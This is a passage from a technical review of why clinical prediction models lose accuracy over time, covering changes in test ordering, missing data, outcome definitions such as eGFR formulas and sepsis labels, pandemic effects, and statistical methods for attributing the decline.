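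The researchers also calculated outcomes for many combinations of risk and treatment effect. They found harmful self-fulfilling models without making extreme assumptions, and in some cases the AUROC was more than 0.1 higher than before. The proofs apply only under narrow conditions, though. Real hospitals usually treated some patients before they had a model, real models use many features, and the mix of patients rarely stays the same. The researchers suggest using the table to review models that went into use without a proper trial, and they recommend randomized trials for new ones.

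### How much this matters in practice

Evidence of feedback in practice is much weaker than the theory. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a national model in the Veterans Health Administration raised more false alarms over time, and that a smaller share of the patients it flagged had the outcome. Successful responses to its alerts would produce that pattern, but so would the steady fall in event rates that made other VA models overpredict when researchers ran them on stored records.

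*Validation is not enough* followed four systems with fixed weights and alert thresholds in routine use at a large Russian medical organization. All four lost calibration, and the losses were more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. This suggests that ordinary data problems can outweigh other causes, but the study did not isolate the effect of staff acting on the scores. It also excluded systems that ran without showing their output, which could have served as a comparison.

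*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that UCLA doctors documented interventions in response to a live model of deaths after surgery, and that the model's AUROC was modestly lower than in development. The study can't show that these interventions caused the drop, because the model was trained on both inpatients and outpatients but tested live only on inpatients. Outpatients rarely die, so excluding them by itself makes it harder to rank patients by risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a well-known outside test of a commercial sepsis model. The model performed poorly, but they suggest this could be partly because staff responded well to its alerts.

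The infection model at Michigan and the blood test models at Stanford lost accuracy in silent tests, which ran live but didn't influence care, so feedback can't have caused their losses.

Many alerts are also likely to have small effects because staff ignore them. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* cites a study of an early-warning system in which nurses ignored most of the alerts. The software then kept repeating the alert for the same patients, which tired the nurses further. In the invented hospital, acting on one alert in five prevents 4 out of 100 deaths. Chance moves the yearly number of deaths by about 9 in either direction, so no one could detect the difference in a single year.

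Refitting would do little damage at that level of response, because 28% of flagged patients would still die, which is above the alert threshold of 25%. If responding to an alert prevents a third of deaths, staff would have to act on more than half of the alerts before a refitted model stopped flagging these patients. Refitting is therefore most dangerous for models that work and that staff trust.

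*From model failure to system harm* notes that staff also accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. If nurses act on every alert in the first year and on almost none in the third, the invented model's AUROC rises from 0.66 back to 0.72. The hospital's yearly check then records an improvement, even though 20 more patients die each year.

Alert fatigue offers no such protection when a score decides who receives a treatment. Under a rule like the one for ECMO, no patient below the cutoff gets it, even if staff ignore alerts. The records therefore can't show whether some of those patients would have survived with the treatment, contrary to their scores.

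## Changes in testing, visits and the recording of outcomes

A hospital record contains only what someone chose to measure, ask or write down. If doctors order a test less often, a model receives more missing values, even if the patients and their treatment stay the same. Testing habits also affect outcome labels, because a laboratory can report an abnormal result only for a patient who was tested.

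### What a test order reveals

Doctors order many tests because they are worried about a patient, so an order is informative even before the result arrives. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of 36 articles, calls this informative presence. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured it for 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the hour, weekday and frequency of the orders predicted survival better than the results did.

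Prediction models can use the fact that staff ordered a test. *Preserving Informative Presence* describes an early-warning model that used age and five vital signs. Adding whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised its AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. The signal is strongest when staff order a test because they suspect a problem. A week after surgery, the odds that doctors had ordered a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, were six times as high for patients who developed an infection as for the others, according to *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*.

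A model that relies on which tests doctors order loses accuracy when doctors start ordering those tests for other reasons. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors order a lactate test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of the 100 die. Of the other 900, 45 die, or 5%. A model that uses only the order predicts a risk of 30% for tested patients and 5% for the rest, with an AUROC of 0.66. The hospital then adds lactate to its standard tests for chest pain, so doctors also test 200 of the previously untested patients, whose risk is still 5%. The model now predicts 125 deaths when 75 occur, and its AUROC falls to 0.63. Refitting lowers the predicted risk for tested patients to the correct 13%, but the AUROC stays at 0.63 because the order doesn't distinguish patients whose doctors were worried from those tested for chest pain.

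*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists new order sets of this kind among the common causes of failure in clinical models. Sepsis models may be especially vulnerable to such changes. University of Michigan researchers found that Epic's widely used sepsis model did no better than chance when given only data from before patients received tests or treatment (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, University of Michigan, 2024). Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from records of what doctors did once they already suspected a problem.

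### When blanks become rarer

Better recording can also make a model less accurate. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses records from a regional health care provider that had tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19. The provider had recorded 40.5% of them as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium that never informed the hospital. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly.

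Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are vaccinated and have a 2% risk of death, while the other 200 have a 10% risk. The hospital has recorded only 400 of the vaccinations. The 600 patients without a record have an average risk of 4.7%, because 400 of them are in fact vaccinated, and the model learns that figure. Once the new form captures every vaccination, only the 200 unvaccinated patients lack a record, but the model still gives them a 4.7% risk. It predicts 25 deaths when 36 occur. Its AUROC still rises from 0.59 to 0.68, because the record now fully separates vaccinated from unvaccinated patients.

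Zhou and colleagues call such a change missingness shift. The patients and their outcomes stay the same, but facts become more or less likely to be recorded. They prove that missingness shift reduces to covariate shift if the record distinguishes "no" from "unknown" and the gaps either occur at random or depend only on features that are always recorded. If the record does not distinguish "no" from "unknown", the change is neither covariate shift nor label shift, and an old model can do worse than no model.

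One of their examples has two features that partly cancel out. With particular numbers, it reads

x₂ = −3x₁ + noise, y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise

where x₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1. A model fitted to complete data learns the weights 3 and 1. If staff stop recording x₁ and the software enters zero, the model predicts y from x₂ alone, still with a weight of 1. The correct weight is now 0.1, because x₂ had mostly been offsetting x₁. The old model's average squared error is 10, while always predicting the average of y would give an error of 2.

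For gaps that occur at random, Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that needs no new outcomes, only how often each feature is filled in before and after the change. Its weakness in hospitals is that the gaps may not be random. For example, patients whose vaccinations a hospital knows about may visit it more often and be sicker than those vaccinated at a pharmacy.

Test orders violate the assumption even more clearly, because they depend on a doctor's suspicion, which the record does not contain. In the lactate example, the model's inputs showed exactly who had been tested, but it still failed. A marker for missing values therefore protects a model against random gaps but makes it more dependent on doctors' ordering habits. Markers and similar summaries were still the most common approach in the review of informative presence, appearing in 24 of the 36 articles.

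### A new formula for kidney function

Outcome labels can change in the same way. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with facts such as age and sex to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A value below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, most laboratories in the claims data that Ji and colleagues scanned switched from an older formula, MDRD, to a newer one, CKD-EPI.

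The insurer's database stored eGFR results from the MDRD and CKD-EPI formulas under different names, so Ji and colleagues had six outcomes for a low eGFR, which differed in the formula and in the adjustment for race. Four of the six met their definition of temporal shift. If a laboratory had switched to CKD-EPI by 2018, a model trained in 2017 to predict a low MDRD result could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys, but the evaluation would count the prediction as an error. The 2017 model for CKD-EPI was trained only on patients of the few laboratories that switched early, and it missed many of the low results in 2018.

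Ji and colleagues then merged the six outcomes into one. Each year, between 2.5% and 3.1% of records had the merged outcome. The 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 data, so the older model was still accurate.

They describe the case as label shift, meaning any change in how often the outcome occurs. The case does not meet the stricter definition, which requires the features typical of each outcome to stay the same. After the switch, the people without a low MDRD result include most of the kidney patients, so the typical features of that group have changed. The outcome rate for patients with the same features has also changed, so each of the six outcomes is a case of concept shift.

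If the timing of a laboratory's switch had been unrelated to its patients, everyone's chance of a low MDRD result would have fallen by the same factor, and the old model would still have ranked patients as well as a new one. The scan showed a gap in AUROC between the two models, so either the laboratories that switched early served different patients or one of the years had too few cases for a good model.

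Calling this change "label shift" could lead someone to apply the standard correction for label shift, which multiplies every patient's odds by a common factor. If low MDRD results fell from 27 to 3 per 1,000 patients, the factor would be about 0.11, and a patient's predicted risk would drop from 50% to 10% even though their kidneys were no better. "A change in the label's definition" describes the problem more accurately and points to the repair that worked.

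Merging results from two formulas is enough when the formulas mostly agree on which patients have an eGFR below 60. A later formula, published in 2021, leaves out race. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* reports that it lowers the estimated number of Americans with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, a 9% drop due only to the change of formula. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that in Amsterdam the new formula gave lower eGFR values for participants of African Surinamese and Ghanaian descent and slightly higher values for all other participants.

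A model trained on labels from the 2009 formula could therefore underpredict kidney disease in Black patients and overpredict it in others. These errors would partly cancel in the total. The Amsterdam study suggests that the effect is small where the eGFR is one of several inputs. The two formulas agreed almost perfectly on who had kidney disease, and a cardiovascular risk score that included kidney function gave nearly identical results with either.

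Hospitals that store creatinine values can measure the effect of the formula change. In *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024) calculated eGFR with both formulas, using blood results from 2016 to 2019 for 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System. Because each person's blood value is the same in both calculations, any difference comes from the formula. A hospital could use the same method to relabel its old records before refitting a model.

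### Cultures and the onset of sepsis

Sepsis has no single test, so researchers infer it from several entries in the record. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which rates organ failure. The rise must occur between 48 hours before and 24 hours after a suspected infection, which software identifies from orders for antibiotics and microbiology samples placed at about the same time. Whether a patient is labelled as having sepsis therefore depends on what doctors order as well as on the patient's organ function.

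Yang, Karstens and colleagues, whose rebuilt sepsis models lost accuracy after the change in diagnosis codes, found that the average recorded onset of sepsis in the Boston intensive care records moved from 9 hours into the stay in the early years to 12 hours in 2017–2019. Staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first 10 hours, and most of the drop occurred between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Antibiotic use hardly changed.

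| Samples | 2008–10 | 2017–19 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | 221,335 | 234,576 | +6% |
| Blood cultures | 171,630 | 144,620 | −16% |
| Sputum | 52,437 | 32,135 | −39% |
| Swabs | 92,304 | 39,677 | −57% |
| Screening for MRSA, a resistant bacterium | 39,086 | 5,657 | −86% |

The largest falls are in swabs and MRSA screens, not in blood cultures. Hospitals often screen patients for MRSA on admission, whether or not they seem infected. If the software counted such a screen as a sign of suspected infection, a newly admitted patient on antibiotics could have met the definition of sepsis within hours, and fewer screens would have removed some of these early cases. In that case, the later average onset may reflect a change in which patients counted as septic more than a change in when they fell ill. Yang and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. Clinicians they interviewed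 suggested another cause, that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships had changed its patients and its sampling practices.

The timing of the onset label also changes how much data the model receives. The data ended six hours before onset, so a patient with onset at hour 9 had three hours of data and one with onset at hour 12 had six. The software filled the rest of the 24-hour table with zeros. A network trained mostly on nearly empty tables later received fuller ones, without any change in how the disease develops.

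The later onset is a plausible cause of the final drop in accuracy, which the diagnosis codes did not explain, but nobody has tested this. One test would be to define onset by the rise in the organ failure score alone, whether or not anyone ordered a culture, and then re-evaluate the same models.

### Labels from codes and labels from laboratory values

Many hospitals instead define outcomes by discharge codes, which payment rules can affect. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. The reported death rate among sepsis patients fell, as one would expect if the group now included milder cases. A model built before the change to predict coded sepsis would have started to predict too few cases, and one that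 predicted deaths among patients coded with sepsis would have started to predict too many deaths.

The supplement recommends clinical definitions that do not depend on billing. The German comparison by Cabanillas Silva and colleagues offers some support, because only the kidney injury models, whose labels came from laboratory criteria, stayed calibrated at both hospitals. But the comparison covers only six models, and the delirium model at the heart center also stayed calibrated, although its labels came from discharge codes. The center's coded rate of delirium rose steeply in the years when the hospital was making extensive efforts to recognize the condition. The team treated the earlier low rates as mislabeling and discarded the data from before 2017, so the stable result for delirium covers only the years after the largest change. The codes also don't include the time of onset, so the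 researchers could not tell whether an alert came before or after the delirium began.

The insurance claims show the reverse pattern. In the scan by Ji and colleagues, abnormal test results shifted far more often than first diagnoses before 2020. The findings conflict partly because the German study found its differences in calibration, while the scan measured only AUROC.

The labels are also built differently. Criteria for kidney injury use the creatinine value itself, whatever formula the laboratory uses to report kidney function. The insurer's labels depended on a result arriving under one particular name, which laboratories can change at any time. A laboratory label is therefore more stable than a code only if it uses the underlying measurement. Even then, someone has to order the test, so a hospital that checks creatinine less often will record fewer kidney injuries. Boston's culture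 orders had a similar effect on recorded cases of early sepsis.

### New assays and fewer tests

Laboratories regularly replace their assays, the chemical procedures behind each test. The supplement to the letter by Finlayson and colleagues gives the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older assays were rarely positive without a heart attack, but high-sensitivity versions can be positive in many other conditions. A model that treats a positive troponin as a heart attack would probably overestimate risk after a laboratory switches to a high-sensitivity assay.

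Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for shifts in the data used by a model that predicts death within two weeks for patients on general medical wards. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Two of the hospitals adopted high-sensitivity troponin tests in February 2015, but the researchers detected no shift.

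The troponin result is limited because the detector compares a trained model's outputs for two groups of patients. It misses any change in a feature to which the model gives little weight. It also misses a change in the outcome rate for patients with the same features if the model's outputs look alike, so the result cannot rule out that patients with the same prediction came to have a different risk.

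The detector did find shifts at another of the hospitals, where doctors had begun to order fewer tests for BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, and D-dimer, a fragment left by dissolving blood clots. Model accuracy changed in several groups of patients. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

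The sizes of these losses are uncertain. Subasri and colleagues looked at many diagnostic groups, some of them small, and their error margins cover only the variation between five training runs with different random starting points, not chance differences in which patients came to the hospital. Still, a change in how often doctors ordered tests affected the model's outputs, while a chemical change in an assay had no detectable effect.

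### Visits and claims in 2020

Patients' decisions also alter records. Finlayson and colleagues mention that people with few or no symptoms rush to get medical tests after a celebrity's diagnosis. A feature such as "had a genetic test for breast cancer" then indicates less risk than before. The pandemic changed such decisions for almost everyone at once, and 62 of the 98 shifted tasks in the scan by Ji and colleagues were from 2020.

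To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a model to distinguish between records from April to December 2019 and records from the same months in 2020, then tested each feature the model used. The frequency of 781 features differed between the years. This count is a poor measure of how large the changes were, because with more than a million people a test can detect very small ones. Office and emergency visits, physical therapy, mammograms, routine blood panels and chemotherapy all became less common, while telemedicine grew.

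Claims for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol fell too, but prescriptions for the drugs that mainly treat them, such as metformin for diabetes, rose, so the illnesses had evidently not become rarer. Patients kept taking their tablets but skipped the appointments where a doctor would have recorded the diagnosis.

A patient with diabetes who stays at home has no recent diabetes code, so the model treats her like a person without the disease. The patients who still come in probably have more urgent problems, so the code now marks a sicker group than the one used to estimate its weight. A model that also uses metformin prescriptions can partly make up for the missing code, but its weights were estimated from the old overlap between the code and the drug. Ji and colleagues tried restricting their models to features that had changed less, and filling in important features that were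 missing, but neither approach solved the problem.

The recorded outcomes changed at the same time. In the claims, a first diagnosis of headache means the first visit at which a doctor billed for headache, so people who have headaches but don't see a doctor count as not having them. The share of records followed by a colonoscopy within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, but the need for colonoscopies probably did not fall by a third.

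Telemedicine adds a smaller complication, because a feature that counts office visits misses telephone appointments. An insurer can count both, but a telephone appointment rarely produces the blood pressure reading or blood test that an office visit would have, so a visit no longer comes with the same amount of other data.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave

The University of Michigan switched off its alerts from Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the spurious alerts to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In a hypothetical ward, 20 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. If 150 feverish COVID-19 patients arrive and 5 of them have it, the share falls from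 20% to 10%, and a model that still gives fever its old weight predicts twice the true risk.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
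|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Some of the rise in the last column comes from healthier patients staying away as hospitals canceled planned operations. This effect could have raised the share to roughly 14% at most, which assumes that none of the 3,525 patients lost between the first and fourth rows would have set off an alert and that the remaining patients produced the same 953 alerts. The other 6 or so percentage points come from 410 additional alerts a day, so hospitals were treating more patients whose data looked like sepsis.

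Those alerts may have been right, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot confirm the explanation that Finlayson and colleagues give for Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues add that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial infections.

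Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no such surge at the two German hospitals they studied. At the community hospital, the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose steadily from 2018, before the pandemic, and at the heart center it stayed close to 13%. However, their figures are yearly averages, which could hide a jump that lasted a few weeks.

### Did the models recover?

Some of the data disrupted by the pandemic returned to normal within months. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examines models that predict death around the time of surgery. During the first wave, the hospital did fewer planned operations, and its surgical patients were sicker. After the second wave, both had almost returned to their earlier levels, but anesthesiologists had begun to record their rating of each patient's general health more often, and they kept doing so.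 A model fitted before 2020 would have been applied to the old mix of patients again, but with fewer missing ratings.

Another model stayed accurate under the new conditions. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a blood culture prediction model from October 2021 to September 2022, while the hospital changed its COVID-19 rules every month. The model's AUROC averaged 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from its original tests, and monitoring found no drift in calibration. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. But the follow-up began a year and a half into the pandemic, so it cannot show whether the model had lost accuracy in 2020 and recovered.

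In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues detected a shift in April 2020, during the first lockdown, but none for the pandemic period as a whole. They report that a model updated whenever the detector found a shift had an AUROC 0.44 higher than the unchanged model. A gain that large is hard to reconcile with a brief disturbance. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, and nothing else in the study suggests it performed that badly.

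Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan had returned to Epic's original sepsis model for its live alerts by the time it adopted the second version. They scored both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits to four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. These figures cannot show whether the original had regained its earlier accuracy, because there are no scores from before 2020 for the same hospitals and the same sepsis definition. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

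The second version depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the model's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The evaluation still depends on testing habits. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan started drawing blood sooner, its next evaluation would include more of these early cases, and the measured accuracy could change even if the model and patients stayed the same.

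## Telling the causes apart

When a model's accuracy falls in the year that a hospital replaces its record software, staff naturally blame the software. Blaming a change because accuracy fell at the same time is sometimes right, but it depends on several assumptions. The fall must be real, not the result of chance or of patients who were harder to rank. The hospital must know the dates of the change and the fall precisely enough to see that they match. Nothing else that affects the model can have changed at about the same time. The suspected change must have altered something the model uses, by enough to explain the size of the fall. It must also have acted alone, because otherwise its share of the loss has no single value.

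### Coincidences and blurred dates

Changes often coincide. For example, the switch to ICD-10 and Medicare's new home nursing codes came three months apart, so an insurer that compares 2015 with 2016 sees both changes at once.

Dates can also be too vague to support the inference. Fernández-Narro could date the break in the Boston hospital's data only to within about a year, so another change there around that time would fit about as well as the switch in codes.

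Even exact dates can mislead about the cause of a decline. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a Veterans Affairs model that scores more than 5 million veterans a year for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In scores taken each December from 2016 to 2020, the share of patients in the top tenth who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUROC stayed stable. Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the pandemic.

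The timing of the pandemic only partly fits the decline in events. The share of patients who had an event had already fallen from 3.9% for the December 2018 scores to 3.1% for the December 2019 scores, a drop of about 20%. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, and if the pandemic had halved events in the last three of those 13 weeks, the rate would have dropped by only about 12%. Something else probably contributed, such as a change in where veterans sought care or in how the VA recorded admissions.

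### Signatures

Each source of change tends to leave its own pattern in the data.

| Source | Speed | Where it appears | What suffers | Clue in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New record software | Overnight | One hospital, on its own date | Ranking and calibration | Features vanish and reappear under other names |
| Late or faulty feed | From the first day of use, or during outages | One hospital | Often ranking | Live and archived values differ for the same patients |
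| Code revision | Overnight, but blurred if the model uses a year of past codes | All hospitals on one date | Both, in models that use codes | Old codes stop, and models without codes hold up better |
| Payment rules | Gradual, or sudden when an insurer stops paying for a code | Patients of one insurer or program | Mainly calibration | Diagnoses rise but test results do not |
| Better treatment | Gradual | Most hospitals, at different speeds | Mainly calibration | Deaths fall among patients with the same features |
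| Staff acting on scores | After the model goes live | Only where staff see the scores | Both | Events fall mostly among flagged patients |
| Testing and visits | Either | One hospital, or all in a pandemic | Both | The share of missing results changes |
| Outcome recording | Usually sudden | Wherever the definition applies | Either | Accuracy falls for coded outcomes but not for deaths or laboratory criteria |

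Based on the last row, a hospital can run a simple check by scoring the same kidney injury predictions against both discharge codes and creatinine values. If accuracy falls only against the codes, the coding is the first thing to investigate.

These patterns are clues to the cause, but they have exceptions. The Israeli insurer's new LDH test kit came into use on a single date, but its effect on risk scores grew over 18 months. Different causes can also produce the same pattern, as better treatment and healthier patients do.

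### Comparing features between two periods

The simplest formal method compares one feature at a time. An analyst subtracts the feature's average in the old period from its average in the new one and divides by its standard deviation. Kolla and colleagues counted a feature as shifted if the result was at least 0.1 in either direction, and found that 19 features had shifted, including measures of office visits, hospital stays and albumin tests.

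A hospital can run the comparison every week because it doesn't require outcome data. However, a shifted feature may be harmless. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that the model may give the feature little importance, or the accuracy measure may be insensitive to the change. Kolla and colleagues tested whether the suspect features explained the drift by refitting the model on 2016 data without them, much as another team had removed diagnosis codes from its sepsis models. The drift was no smaller by any measure.

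The paper lists the shifted inputs among the contributors to drift, but its own figures suggest that a lower event rate explains nearly all of the decline in the share of flagged patients who had an event. The VA ranks patients and flags the top tenth, so it flags about 10% however many events occur. In both the first year and the last, that group contained 48% of the patients who had events. The event rate, however, fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. With 48% of those patients flagged in both years, that drop alone would lower the share from 18.2% to 14.4%.

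Comparing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. The share of patients with a diabetes code and the share taking metformin can both stay the same while fewer patients have both. Fernández-Narro therefore combined the features into three dimensions before comparing years, but these kept only 15% of the variation in the data.

### Training a classifier to tell the periods apart

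An analyst can use a classifier to check all features together for differences between two periods. The analyst pools records from both periods, labels each with its period, trains the classifier on some of the patients to predict the label from the features, and tests it on the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference between the periods, and an AUROC near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart. The features with the largest weights are worth inspecting more closely. Ji and colleagues used this approach to find what had changed in insurance claims between 2019 and 2020.

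The method detects any difference between the two periods, whether or not it affects the risk model. If the records include raw diagnosis codes, a classifier can separate 2014 from 2016 almost perfectly by the form of the codes, even if the hospital's risk model uses none of them. The method also misses changes in outcomes, because the classifier isn't given them. If a new drug halves deaths among patients with the same features, the classifier's AUROC stays at 0.5 even though the risk model now greatly overestimates deaths.

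### Testing whether a feature's effect has changed

Finding such a change requires outcomes from both periods. The analyst fits one regression to all the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx + ct + dxt

Here p is the risk, x is the feature, and t is 0 in the old period and 1 in the new one. The coefficient c measures the change in level, and d measures the change in the feature's weight. If a treatment halves everyone's odds of death, c is −0.69 and d is 0. For the hypothetical drug that helped only patients with one diagnosis, c is 0 and d is −0.81. The Silesian study of intensive care used a version of this test with five periods.

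Ji and colleagues used a stricter rule. They fitted separate models to adjacent years and flagged a feature only if the 95% interval for its weight was entirely above zero in one year and entirely below zero in the other. With this rule, they flagged heart failure as a changed predictor of consultations. The rule would miss the drug's effect, because the diagnosis still has a positive weight afterward.

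The regression needs enough events for every feature and the right mathematical form. It can also find changes too small to matter. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one feature's effect changed a lot and another's only slightly. The regression correctly flagged both, but only the larger change had appreciably harmed the model's performance. The regression also doesn't show why a weight changed. For example, a diagnosis can become a weaker predictor of death because treatment improved or because coders began to record milder cases.

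### Splitting a loss into parts

None of these methods measures how much each change reduced accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a rise in a model's average error into a part from a change in the mix of patients, P(X), and a part from a change in how the outcome depends on the features, P(Y|X). It compares this dependence between the two periods only for kinds of patients that are common in both.

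Suppose a hypothetical hospital has simple and complex cases:

| | Share before | Share after | Model's error before | Model's error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Complex cases | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The average error rises from 0.14 to 0.25. To split the rise, the analyst:

1. trains a classifier, on equal numbers of patients from each period, to estimate the probability π that a patient comes from the new one;
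2. gives each old patient the weight π and each new patient the weight 1 − π, which turns both groups into the same shared mix, here 68% simple and 32% complex;
3. calculates the average error of the reweighted old patients (0.163) and of the reweighted new patients (0.195);
4. subtracts along the chain 0.14, 0.163, 0.195, 0.25.

In the middle step, the two periods have the same mix of patients, so the loss of 0.032 comes from the changed link. The losses in the outer steps, 0.023 and 0.055, come from the changed mix. The split depends partly on which shared mix is used. The loss from the changed link would be 0.02 with the old mix and 0.05 with the new one. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions changed little between the reasonable choices they tried.

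The method needs outcomes from both periods, although fewer new ones than refitting a model would require. It also needs an error that analysts can calculate for each patient, such as the Brier score. The AUROC is unsuitable because it compares pairs of patients. However, the Brier score can improve because deaths become rarer, as in the first invented hospital. The method would then count the concept shift as an improvement even though every predicted risk had become too high.

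A missing feature can make a method attribute accuracy loss to the wrong cause. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X), although the researchers had created the problem by omitting a feature that differed between the two populations. With education added, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Similarly, a hospital's shift toward sicker patients would look like concept shift if its records did not capture how sick they were.

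### When two causes interact

Suppose a hypothetical hospital starts to admit a new group of patients in the same year that it changes its data feed. The AUROC of its model depends on both:

| | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Old patients | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| New patients | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The total loss is 0.10. If an analyst counts the feed first, its share is 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03, and the patients account for the other 0.07. If the analyst counts the patients first, their share is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, and the feed accounts for the other 0.08. Neither order is more correct. Separately, the two changes would have caused losses of 0.03 and 0.02, or 0.05 in total. The other 0.05 arises only when they occur together. For example, the new patients may have long drug histories, which the new feed delivers late.

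The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, averages each cause's share of the drop over every order in which the causes could be introduced. The feed's share is (0.03 + 0.08)/2 = 0.055 and the patients' share is 0.045. The shares always add up to the total drop, but a cause's share can differ from the gain from fixing it. Restoring the old feed while the new patients stay would raise the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.78, a gain of 0.08 rather than 0.055.

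Two of the four figures describe situations that never occurred. A hospital can sometimes create the missing dataset, as the Michigan team did when it extracted the same year's records a second time from the archive. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) estimates such figures from existing data. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, for example that age affects vital signs and both affect death. The diagram divides the data into parts that could change separately, in this example the mix of ages, the vital signs typical of each age, and the death rate for given ages and vital signs. The analyst then reweights old patients to imitate every combination of old and new parts and calculates the model's error in each. The effect of each part is the change in error when it switches from old to new, averaged over every order in which the parts could have changed.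 Three parts require eight combinations, and each further part doubles the number.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained at four Midwestern hospitals and tested on 250 patients from four Southern ones. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew one cause in advance. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score (0.0108 of 0.0366) to age. When they added more older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The two figures are encouragingly close, but the true share is unknown.

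The method assumes that the diagram is right, that the data include every variable in it, and that the parts change independently. It also assumes that every value in the new period had some chance of occurring in the old one. A new diagnosis code breaks this last assumption, because no patients in the old period have the code and so there are none to reweight. Cai and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since periods with entirely different codes have no shared patients. Both methods therefore work worst on raw data after a code revision or a change of record software, two of the causes that hospitals most need to measure. Mapping the old and new codes to common categories restores some overlap, but the result then also depends on the mapping.

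### Attribution in hospitals

Singh and colleagues look for groups of patients in whom a model became much worse, then test which features could explain the decline. They applied the method to a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients.

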